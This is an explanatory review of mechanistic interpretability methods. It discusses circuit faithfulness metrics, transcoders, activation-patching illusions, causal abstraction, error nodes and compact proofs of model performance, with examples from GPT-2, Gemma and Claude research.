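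CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit with a fraction k of the edges. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve; higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1; 0 is best. Since k runs from 0 to 1, both are averages over circuit sizes. The benchmark estimates the areas by joining neighbouring points with straight lines.

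A program scores well on CPR by finding components that help the model give the right answer, and on CMD by finding components that together reproduce the model's behaviour, including any that hurt performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a research competition that used both measures, suggests that CMD may be more useful for explaining a model's full algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable.

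The benchmark builds the circuits differently for each measure. For CPR it keeps the edges with the highest scores, so edges that work against the right answer come last, while for CMD it keeps the edges with the largest effects in either direction. Many of the CPR scores above 1 arise because a circuit can outperform the full model if it includes the components that raise the right answer's logit and omits those that lower it, as Wang and colleagues' circuit did without its Negative Name Mover Heads. On the name task in Gemma-2, a model with about 2 billion weights, circuits from one version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.70, meaning they produced 3.7 times the full model's effect, averaged over circuit sizes. When the benchmark instead chose edges by the size of their effect, the same version had a CMD of 0.04, close to a perfect match.

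CMD prevents a high score at one size from offsetting a low score at another. High and low scores on different prompts can still offset each other, because f is already an average over prompts at each size. The circuit that scored 94 percent in the four-prompt example would therefore appear only 0.06 from the model.

Both measures also depend mostly on large circuits. Of the ten circuit sizes, the four smallest, with at most 1 percent of the edges, together account for about 1.4 percent of the weight in the calculation, while the three largest, with 20 percent or more, account for 85 percent. This is why random circuits often have a CPR of about 0.25. They recover almost nothing until they include most of the network, but the full network scores 1 by definition. The straight line from 0 at half the edges to 1 at all of them adds an area of 0.25. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence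 about circuits small enough for a person to understand.

The benchmark tests every circuit with the same ablation, which uses activations from an altered prompt. This makes its scores comparable, but it also favours programs that search with that ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the program EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with activations from an altered prompt and 0.28 when it searched with averages. The developers expected this, because the first search more closely resembles the test.

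### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues reported that the worse of two equal-sized circuits can get the better faithfulness score. They ran four circuit-finding programs 30 times each on four tasks with published circuits, including the name and Python tasks, and made each new circuit the same size as the published one. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts using KL divergence. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including when the model was wrong. For a task about completing a range of years, they counted correct answers instead.

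They then compared pairs of circuits from the same program and task, using resample ablation throughout the second test. When the faithfulness score was also measured with resample ablation, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the second set of prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the program. The number in brackets in the table shows how many percentage points worse it did, on average, in those pairs.

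| Program | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses under resample ablation are small, equivalent to one or two answers in 100. Some disagreement is also unsurprising, since KL divergence reflects the whole distribution and the second test reflects only the answer. But the other metrics Geng and colleagues tried were only slightly better. With the four programs pooled, the logit difference misranked 16.4 percent of pairs and the probability difference 17.6 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for KL divergence.

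The failures were larger when Geng and colleagues made their own alternatives by swapping edges in and out of the published circuits. On the year task, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 53.4 percent of circuit pairs, which is no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave correct answers 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

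Geng and colleagues attribute many of these failures to context distortion, the change that ablation makes in a circuit's own inputs. One circuit may score higher than another because this change disrupts it less, not because it matches the model better. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least half a percentage point. They left both circuits in each pair unchanged and restored some of the original signals from outside them. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections they considered was enough.

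This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that restoring original signals generally favours the better circuit, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets per pair and needed only one to work. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues do not propose the procedure as a new score.

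Geng and colleagues' standard for the better circuit is also open to question, because it relies on resample ablation, and a different ablation might rank some pairs of circuits differently. By this standard, the published Python circuit agreed with the full model on only 34 percent of prompts, compared with 99 percent for the published name circuit. They could not avoid choosing an ablation by observing how a circuit behaves, because its behaviour is undefined until someone specifies what input it receives from the rest of the network.

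### Why 90 percent is not a standard

Whether a circuit that scores at least 90 percent is a good idealization depends on the ablation method and the research question. Under zero ablation, such a score supports the claim that the circuit could do most of the task if the rest of the network's activations were set to zero. Under mean ablation, it supports the claim that the circuit could do so if those activations were fixed at their average values. A researcher can have good reason to accept one of these idealizations and reject the other. Someone who asks how GPT-2 small chooses between two names can assume that the rest of the network always signals that a name comes next. Someone who asks why the model outputs a name at all can't, because that assumption removes what they want to explain, just as a model that assumes an infinite population can't explain genetic drift.

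Even if everyone used the same ablation, a faithfulness threshold could reject a circuit that is far better for predicting the model's answers than one it accepts. The circuit that scored 7, 6, 3 and −1 would pass a threshold of 90 percent. A circuit that scores 3.4 on all four prompts would fail because it recovers 85 percent, although it is off by only 0.6 each time and gets every answer right.

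A fixed threshold can still be useful within a study, for instance as a stopping rule for a search program. Wu and colleagues consider faithfulness informative for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows, which only requires keeping the test the same. But whether the omitted parts are negligible depends on the question being asked, so a single threshold can't settle this for every question.

Researchers could instead require a circuit to score well under several ablations. This would be a form of de-idealization, since it checks whether the result holds under different false assumptions. But it may be too demanding for small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* reports that, in models without its additional training, the circuits that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the network's edges. A circuit can also fail for a harmless reason. In the compiled model that counts the letter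 x, the circuit without the position edge fails under zero ablation, even though it omits only information that is the same for every input.

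## Can a circuit score well and still misdescribe the mechanism?

One program might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are out of order, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Someone who sees only the sorted lists can't tell which program produced them. A faithfulness score has the same limitation, because it measures how well a circuit's output matches the model's without checking the steps in between.

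*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary circuit test covers little. Three variables are enough to describe the whole test: the model's input, its output, and a switch for whether researchers have cut the connections outside the circuit. None of them represents a step inside the circuit.

Even when a circuit is made of the model's own components, a researcher can be wrong about what those components do, and the intact model may also reach the answer by another route. Some circuits instead use trained substitutes for the model's components, and a substitute may compute the same output in a different way.

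### A substitute that memorises

Single neurons in an MLP layer often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers sometimes replace the layer with a transcoder, a separate network trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. In an informal Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how this penalty can produce a feature that the original layer lacks.

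The original layer in this toy model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If x is −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Olah trained a transcoder on lists whose entries were either 0 or random numbers between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these units.

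Olah then repeated one particular list, p, throughout the training data. Its first three entries are 1 and the rest are 0. When p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature, which contributes this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here p · x is the sum of the first three entries of the input, and training sets the numbers λ and b. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, the sum is 3, so the feature has the value 1 and puts a 1 in each of the first three places, which is correct. When the input has a single 1, the sum is at most 1 and the feature stays at 0. The transcoder has memorised p, whereas the original layer treats p as three separate numbers.

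The transcoder memorises p because of the sparsity penalty. Copying the original mechanism takes three active features on p, while the memorised feature is enough by itself, and this reduces the total penalty more the more often p appears. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three entries also shifted so that they no longer responded to p. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether memorised features formed.

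The original layer and the transcoder give different outputs if the first entry of p falls from 1 to 0.9. The original layer then returns 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three places. With only the memorised feature active, the sum is 2.9 and the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A circuit built from this feature would wrongly show the first entry influencing the second and third outputs.

The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah's fix was to penalise the transcoder for differences between its Jacobian and the layer's. Comparing the full tables would have taken a great deal of computation, so training compared how the transcoder and the layer responded to changes in random directions. This removed the memorised feature, though it left some other features slightly distorted.

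Olah does not present this as a general solution. A transcoder could match the Jacobian by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which adds little to the sparsity penalty. In real models, single neurons also seem to help represent several features, so an exact match would copy side effects of this sharing along with the mechanism. Olah calls the results preliminary and notes that a transcoder can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because it replaces only one step.

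*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides some evidence on how far transcoders diverge in practice. It describes a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but lets only eight be active at a time, which makes most of them fairly easy to interpret. Researchers can then compare a transcoder's features with known neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the middle layer with the same number of features and the same limit of eight, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly.

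The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of about 1 percent, but it recovered the neurons much less well. Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron to its closest feature and measured the pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.71 for what the neurons write and 0.56 for what they respond to. These averages weight rare and common neurons equally, so part of the mismatch may hardly affect the output.

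Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the transcoder outperformed a sparse autoencoder, a similar tool that uses only the layer's output. They argue that a transcoder cannot learn unfaithful solutions, because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across the input distribution. Olah's example shows that this isn't true in general, and their own results show a close match in output but only a partial match in mechanism.

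### Familiar inputs and new ones

An explanation that gets the mechanism wrong may fail on inputs unlike those that researchers used to find it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studied this with small transformers that complete sequences of brackets. The sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep in training. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

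The researchers simplified the second attention layer, where the model does this. The layer's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, are vectors of 32 numbers. Projecting them onto as few as four dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the simplified model often disagreed with the full model, which was still almost always right.

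Another simplification put all of the attention on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the full model well except on nesting deeper than in training, where the full model was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified one did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make the original look less or more capable than it is. The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

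Friedman and colleagues simplified what an attention head receives and did not test whole circuits, but Rai and colleagues later found that many circuits don't carry over between variants of a task, which supports a similar conclusion. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that explanations are most useful when they predict what a system will do in new circumstances. They warn that a search on a narrow set of inputs may find an internal variable that exists only for those inputs, and that more powerful search methods make this more likely. They also cite more encouraging work, in which variables found by simple linear methods helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task.

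### A path the model does not normally use

Interventions on a model can also mislead. In activation patching, researchers run a model on prompt A, record an activation, and insert it into a run on prompt B. In a finer version, they replace only the part of the activation along one direction. If the model then behaves as if some feature of the prompt had changed, they may conclude that the direction carries this feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong.

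For example, suppose an MLP's activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first number differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching either number alone from one prompt to the other therefore doesn't change the answer.

Now patch along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1)/√2. A is √2 further along the diagonal than B, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation:

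(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The diagonal appears to carry the feature only because it combines a difference that doesn't affect the model's output with a pathway that wasn't in use.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to carry the position of the names in Wang and colleagues' task, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to their circuit. The same effect helps explain how earlier researchers could edit weights that didn't store a fact and still change the model's recall of it. The two numbers could instead come from two real mechanisms that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues doubt this, because their results would then imply that almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature contains such a pair.

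They do not reject the method, and they found another direction for the same information that passed additional tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard later argued that a mapping between an algorithm and a network can give researchers control without explaining much, and that it is more likely to predict new behaviour if it uses parts native to how the network works. By that standard, the diagonal is a way to steer the model but a poor explanation of what it normally does.

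### When the model can do without the circuit

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits in their sparse model. For each of 16 prompts, they added MLP neurons to a circuit, with all other neurons set to zero, until the predicted word had at least 95 percent of its probability in the full model. They succeeded for 15 prompts within a limit of 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. They then restored the other neurons and removed the circuit. The table gives both results for four prompts, as shares of the full model's probability.

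| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Circuit alone | Model without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| eat | 11 | 95.6% | 19.8% |
| treasure | 12 | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| mirror | 3 | 96.1% | 90.5% |

The circuits have nearly the same faithfulness, but the model depends on some of them far more than others. In 6 of the 15 cases, removing the circuit left more than 30 percent of the probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways that support the same word.

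The extreme case is the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the". The full model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9 percent, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. The figures in the table imply odds of about 24 to 1 for the three neurons alone and about 9 to 1 for the model without them. Either part is enough to predict the word, but neither matches the full model's confidence. The faithfulness score is high despite this gap because probabilities change little near 100 percent. The three neurons contribute to the prediction, even though it survives without them, but they are not the whole mechanism.

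The two tests can't show whether the other pathway is active on an ordinary run or only takes over when the circuit is removed, as some backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation has to include redundant mechanisms. In an AI Alignment Forum post comparing several ways of testing explanations, Erik considers a network that runs two copies of a mechanism and averages them. An explanation that describes only one copy fails some of the tests but would often pass another. Erik thinks it's unclear whether the second copy is important if researchers care only about how the network behaves on actual inputs.

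Removing the circuit is a test of necessity. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, combined it with two other checks. Khadka used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, to train a program that finds circuits in GPT-2 small. The reward favours small circuits that stay above a target level of faithfulness, so the program might learn to find circuits that score well without capturing the mechanism. The three checks are:

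- Necessity: removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour.
- Specificity: a random circuit of the same size should fail.
- Recovery: the circuit should contain the components that people had already identified for the behaviour.

Khadka applied the trained program to seven new behaviours, and it found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result of cutting every edge, the model scored between −0.05 and 0.04 without the circuit. The random circuits scored 0.00 every time. Six of the behaviours had known components. The circuits contained all the known components for four of these behaviours, 11 of 12 for another, and 7 of 8 for the last.

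These results rule out some gross failures, but the checks are not very demanding. Even the largest circuit has less than 4 percent of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and so few edges chosen at random will rarely form a working path. A larger circuit passes the necessity check more easily because removing more edges does more damage. For a task about choosing "he" or "she", Khadka's program kept 628 edges, while ACDC, an older search program, reached a faithfulness of 0.94 with only 67. A circuit can therefore pass all three checks while including many unnecessary edges. Only the recovery check compares the circuit with an independent account of the mechanism, and it is only as reliable as the earlier research.

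### Testing an intermediate step

Causal abstraction sets a higher standard by requiring that interventions on a simple model, such as an algorithm, have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Researchers often test this with interchange interventions, in which they take the value of an internal step on one input and insert it into a run on another. They do this in both the algorithm and the network, then compare the outputs.

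An example adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard uses four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether each pair of inputs matches, then whether the two results agree:

B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network first calculates the differences d₁ = |x₁ − x₂| and d₂ = |x₃ − x₄|, using two neurons for each. Its output is

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

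An output of 0 counts as the answer 1, and a positive output counts as the answer 0. The hypothesis is that the neurons for d₂ correspond to B₂. The test has three steps:

1. **Run both inputs normally.** On the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), the algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C = 0. The network has d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, so y = 0.01 and it also answers 0. On the source input (0, 1, 1, 1), B₂ is 1 and d₂ is 0, and both again answer 0.
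2. **Intervene on the algorithm.** Run the base input again, but set B₂ to 1, its value on the source input. Now B₁ and B₂ are both 1, so C = 1.
3. **Intervene on the network.** Run the base input again, but give the neurons for d₂ their values from the source input. Now d₁ and d₂ are both 0, so y = 0 and the network also answers 1.

Neither input normally produces the answer 1, so the result depends on the intermediate step. Another network might give the right answer on every input but work differently, with one unit storing B₁ and the other storing the final answer and passing it on. If a researcher assumes that the second unit stores B₂ and repeats the test, the source input supplies a 0, so the network outputs 0 when the algorithm outputs 1. An ordinary comparison of outputs would not have detected the mistake.

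Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of interchange interventions on which the algorithm and the network agree. Even a perfect score has limits, because the measure compares only final outputs. Erik points out that an explanation can contain invented steps as long as they don't affect the output. If a network always gives the same answer, any set of steps that ends in that answer passes. Erik therefore also considers a method that compares each step in the explanation with the corresponding step in the network.

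The result also depends on how researchers translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The second network passes if they define B₂ as whether its two units agree, although intervening on B₂ then means rewriting several parts of the network at once. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly weak conditions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some translation makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers can therefore use causal abstraction to rule out a wrong mechanism only if they restrict which translations they allow.

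### Approximate at every step

Exact causal abstraction lets an explanation leave things out (abstraction). In the example, the algorithm has no variable for the neurons that calculate |d₁ − d₂|. But exact causal abstraction rules out false descriptions of the steps an explanation includes (idealization), because some intervention would then have the wrong effect. By this standard, the three-step procedure for choosing between names does not explain GPT-2 small, since the model sometimes prefers the wrong name.

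Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. Researchers choose which interventions to test and how often, how to measure the difference between results, and whether to report the average or the worst case. This version allows idealization, but it requires the same kinds of choices as a faithfulness score, and an average can again hide a class of failures.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a standard they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's, for inputs from a given distribution. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs match.

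Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for mechanistic explanations permits, in practice, false assumptions that cause only small errors at each layer, although it seems at first to exclude idealization. They say that these explanations should describe real entities and leave no unexplained gaps, unlike explanations that may use idealizations to make something understandable. But an explanation can meet their definition to a greater or lesser degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the right level of precision depends on the explanation's purpose, such as steering a model roughly or guaranteeing its safety.

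Many idealizations in science would fail that test. The usual derivation of the ideal gas law is badly wrong about the molecules but gives nearly the right pressure. A circuit resembles this derivation if ablation changes its internal signals but barely changes its output. Potochnik could accept such a circuit if it captured a causal pattern that the network follows. Under explanatory faithfulness, the distorted signals would count against the circuit even if its output were perfect.

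A close match at every layer doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either. Olah's transcoder can reproduce the layer's output on p while computing it differently, and comparing activations on the training inputs could miss the difference. To detect it, researchers have to check how the layer and its substitute respond to changes, as the Jacobian penalty does. Small errors can also accumulate. Erik gives the example of two simulations of a double pendulum, a chaotic system, that differ only in how many digits they keep. They agree almost exactly at each step, but their predictions eventually become completely different.

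The most accurate description also may not be the best explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard, two of whom helped develop causal abstraction as a framework for interpretability, imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm on every input except one. An algorithm that included the exception would match the network exactly. But they suggest that the simple algorithm, though idealized, might explain more, because it is likely to be a better guide to new cases and lets researchers describe the exception as a mistake. This defence requires evidence about the network's intermediate steps, since a wrong answer is a mistake in carrying out an algorithm only if the network follows that algorithm on other inputs.

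## How can the unexplained remainder be kept in view?

The remainder is whatever a circuit leaves unexplained. Researchers can safely ignore it if its effect is small or if it is irrelevant to their question. If they know only that it exists, they can at least avoid presenting a partial explanation as a complete one. Physicists face a similar problem with models like the ideal gas law. They sometimes use de-idealization, relaxing a false assumption to see whether the model's conclusions still hold.

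### Relaxing a false assumption

Philosophers usually trace the standard account to Ernan McMullin, who argued in 1985 that scientists can justify a simplified model by gradually adding back what it ignores. Luo and Chua discuss one of his examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for it to matter slightly. Arnold Sommerfeld later included it, and his version predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed. Sommerfeld's version also gives Bohr's results when the electron is slow compared with light, so Bohr's main results didn't depend on ignoring relativity.

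Some philosophers think this demands too much. Weisberg takes de-idealization to aim at a complete representation of the target, which nobody has. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan add that scientists rarely start from a complete description and simplify it, so they usually have no simplifying steps to reverse.

Luo and Chua reply that a justification requires much less. Scientists only have to show that an idealized model is close to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. How close it must be, and in what respects, depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing, but not for studying facial expressions. Luo and Chua describe three procedures:

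- Intra-model de-idealization varies a quantity within one family of models. The van der Waals equation and the ideal gas law are related in this way.
- Inter-model de-idealization looks for the same feature in models built in different ways. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities in them came from this assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later derived singularities without it. The comparison can also cross domains, as when physicists defend an idealized account of the energy in gravitational waves by comparing them with electromagnetic waves.
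- Measurement de-idealization compares successive versions of a model with measurements and uses the pattern in the errors to decide what to change. Newton's theory at first gave only about half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut accounted for the rest by carrying the calculation one step further.

Circuit research has counterparts to all three. Restoring a circuit's omitted parts step by step resembles intra-model de-idealization. Restoring the full network would explain nothing, so the useful evidence comes from the intermediate steps.

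Inter-model de-idealization corresponds to finding the same mechanism by different methods. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59, and found one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Earlier researchers examining individual neurons also found that language models add by combining rough estimates with rules about digits. The finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on the simplifications of one method.

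Zhang and colleagues came close to measurement de-idealization in their study of the 26-head circuit, because they used the errors that the circuit failed to reproduce to identify what it was missing.

### Adding parts and plotting the result

Researchers can plot how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers as they add components to it. Marks and colleagues did this for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, about 100 features recovered most of the performance, but recovering half with neurons took about 1,500. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. These results cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the early parts respond to particular words and the test prompts contained different ones.

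A curve that rises steeply and then levels off suggests that a few components account for most of the behaviour. A slow, steady climb suggests that the behaviour is spread over many components, in which case any cutoff is arbitrary. A sudden late rise suggests that the smaller circuits lacked something their other components depend on.

The shape of the curve relating circuit size to faithfulness also depends on the units researchers count. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) allows a circuit to include an edge at some positions in the text but not others. This gives a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than including each edge everywhere or nowhere. The network is the same in both cases, so a shallow curve may only mean that the units fit the mechanism badly.

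A flat curve can mislead too, because the added components may cancel one another. The curve may also be flat for one measure and steep for another. The components that Zhang and colleagues added to the 26-head circuit greatly improved its agreement with the model's errors, but not with its right answers. Anyone who plotted only the right answers would have seen no reason to add them.

Physicists have a better reason to trust the flat end of their curve, because they know why the later terms of the virial expansion shrink in a thin gas. Circuit researchers usually have no such theory of the parts they omit. A flat curve shows that the net effect of the remainder is small on one measure and one set of prompts, but not that it would stay small on others.

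### Error nodes

Instead of leaving the remainder out, researchers can give it a place in the circuit. Marks and colleagues built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. The sum is never quite right, so they added a term for the difference:

x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each v is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. The error term ε(x) is the part of x that the features miss, so the equation is exact. Marks and colleagues treated each error term as a node in the graph. They estimated the importance of error terms and features in the same way, by how much the model's preference between two verb forms would change if the node took its value from a prompt with a different subject.

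Removing all of these error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how much performance even large circuits could recover. Removing those for the attention and MLP layers did less damage. However, the error nodes could not do the task by themselves. Ablating only a few of a circuit's features eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. Because an error node can carry everything the features missed in a whole activation, it also makes a feature circuit look smaller than it is in comparisons with circuits of single neurons.

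Ameisen and colleagues used error nodes to study much larger models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with these features, the new network's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

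To study a single prompt, they made this network match the original exactly by adding error nodes for the differences between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, shows how features and error nodes affect other features and the output. The exact match is not evidence that the explanation is complete, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Error nodes have only outgoing edges, so the graph shows what the missing computation affects but not what produced it.

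In the largest transcoders, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To estimate how much these errors matter to the output, Ameisen and colleagues calculated two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the words of the prompt instead of error nodes. It gives more weight to nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt.

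Small gaps compound along a path. Suppose every node gets 80 percent of its input from features or words and 20 percent from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 if every path has two steps, and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if every path has four. In one real graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. A graph of the same prompt built with separate transcoders for each layer, which tend to produce longer paths, had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

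The main version of these scores uses the size of each influence and ignores its sign. Two error nodes that push the output in opposite directions therefore both count against the graph, whereas their effects could cancel in an ordinary faithfulness score.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before they read it, and the nodes they remove then count as errors too. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt about an acronym, which form another recovery curve:

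| Nodes kept | Completeness score | Gain per 10 added nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.004 |

The curve flattens quickly, and at 236 nodes 0.13 is still missing. Restoring more features could recover some of this, but not the part that comes from the original error nodes, because the transcoder has no features for it.

Error nodes don't capture everything a graph leaves unexplained. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Because they fixed the attention patterns, no node represents this effect.

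The features may also work differently from the MLPs they replace, as in Olah's toy model, where the transcoder memorised a list. When Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both the corrected network and the original, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word before the model began the line that ends with it. They could not tell whether the model doesn't always plan ahead or whether the transcoder sometimes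 misses the relevant features.

A partial graph can still contain a correct path. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, though the graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

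Error nodes show that a remainder exists, and the scores estimate how much influence passes through it on a given prompt. Researchers know not to treat the explanation as complete when that influence is large, but they need experiments on the original model even when it is small, because the graph may show the wrong mechanism or leave out the role of attention.

### Proving a limit on the remainder

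Ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a model with one value or a sample of values, and other values might do more damage. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) considers the most damaging values instead. If the model's accuracy would be at least 95 percent even with those values, its real accuracy must be at least that high.

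The test of this idea used 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs. They attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so if the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the head puts about 53 percent of its attention on the 50.

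There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. But that takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism to find shorter proofs. For instance, they showed that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related inputs with four. The table compares four of their 102 proof strategies.

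| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| How the model's parts combine | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also that attention grows with the size of the number | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also a cheaper approximation of the attention calculation | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

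The last column measures the remainder directly, as the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure hold. With no understanding of the model, they would need a separate score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities of a good explanation. A tight bound indicates accuracy, and a short proof indicates simplicity. Checking every input gives a perfect bound but a very long proof, which fits the intuition that it explains nothing.

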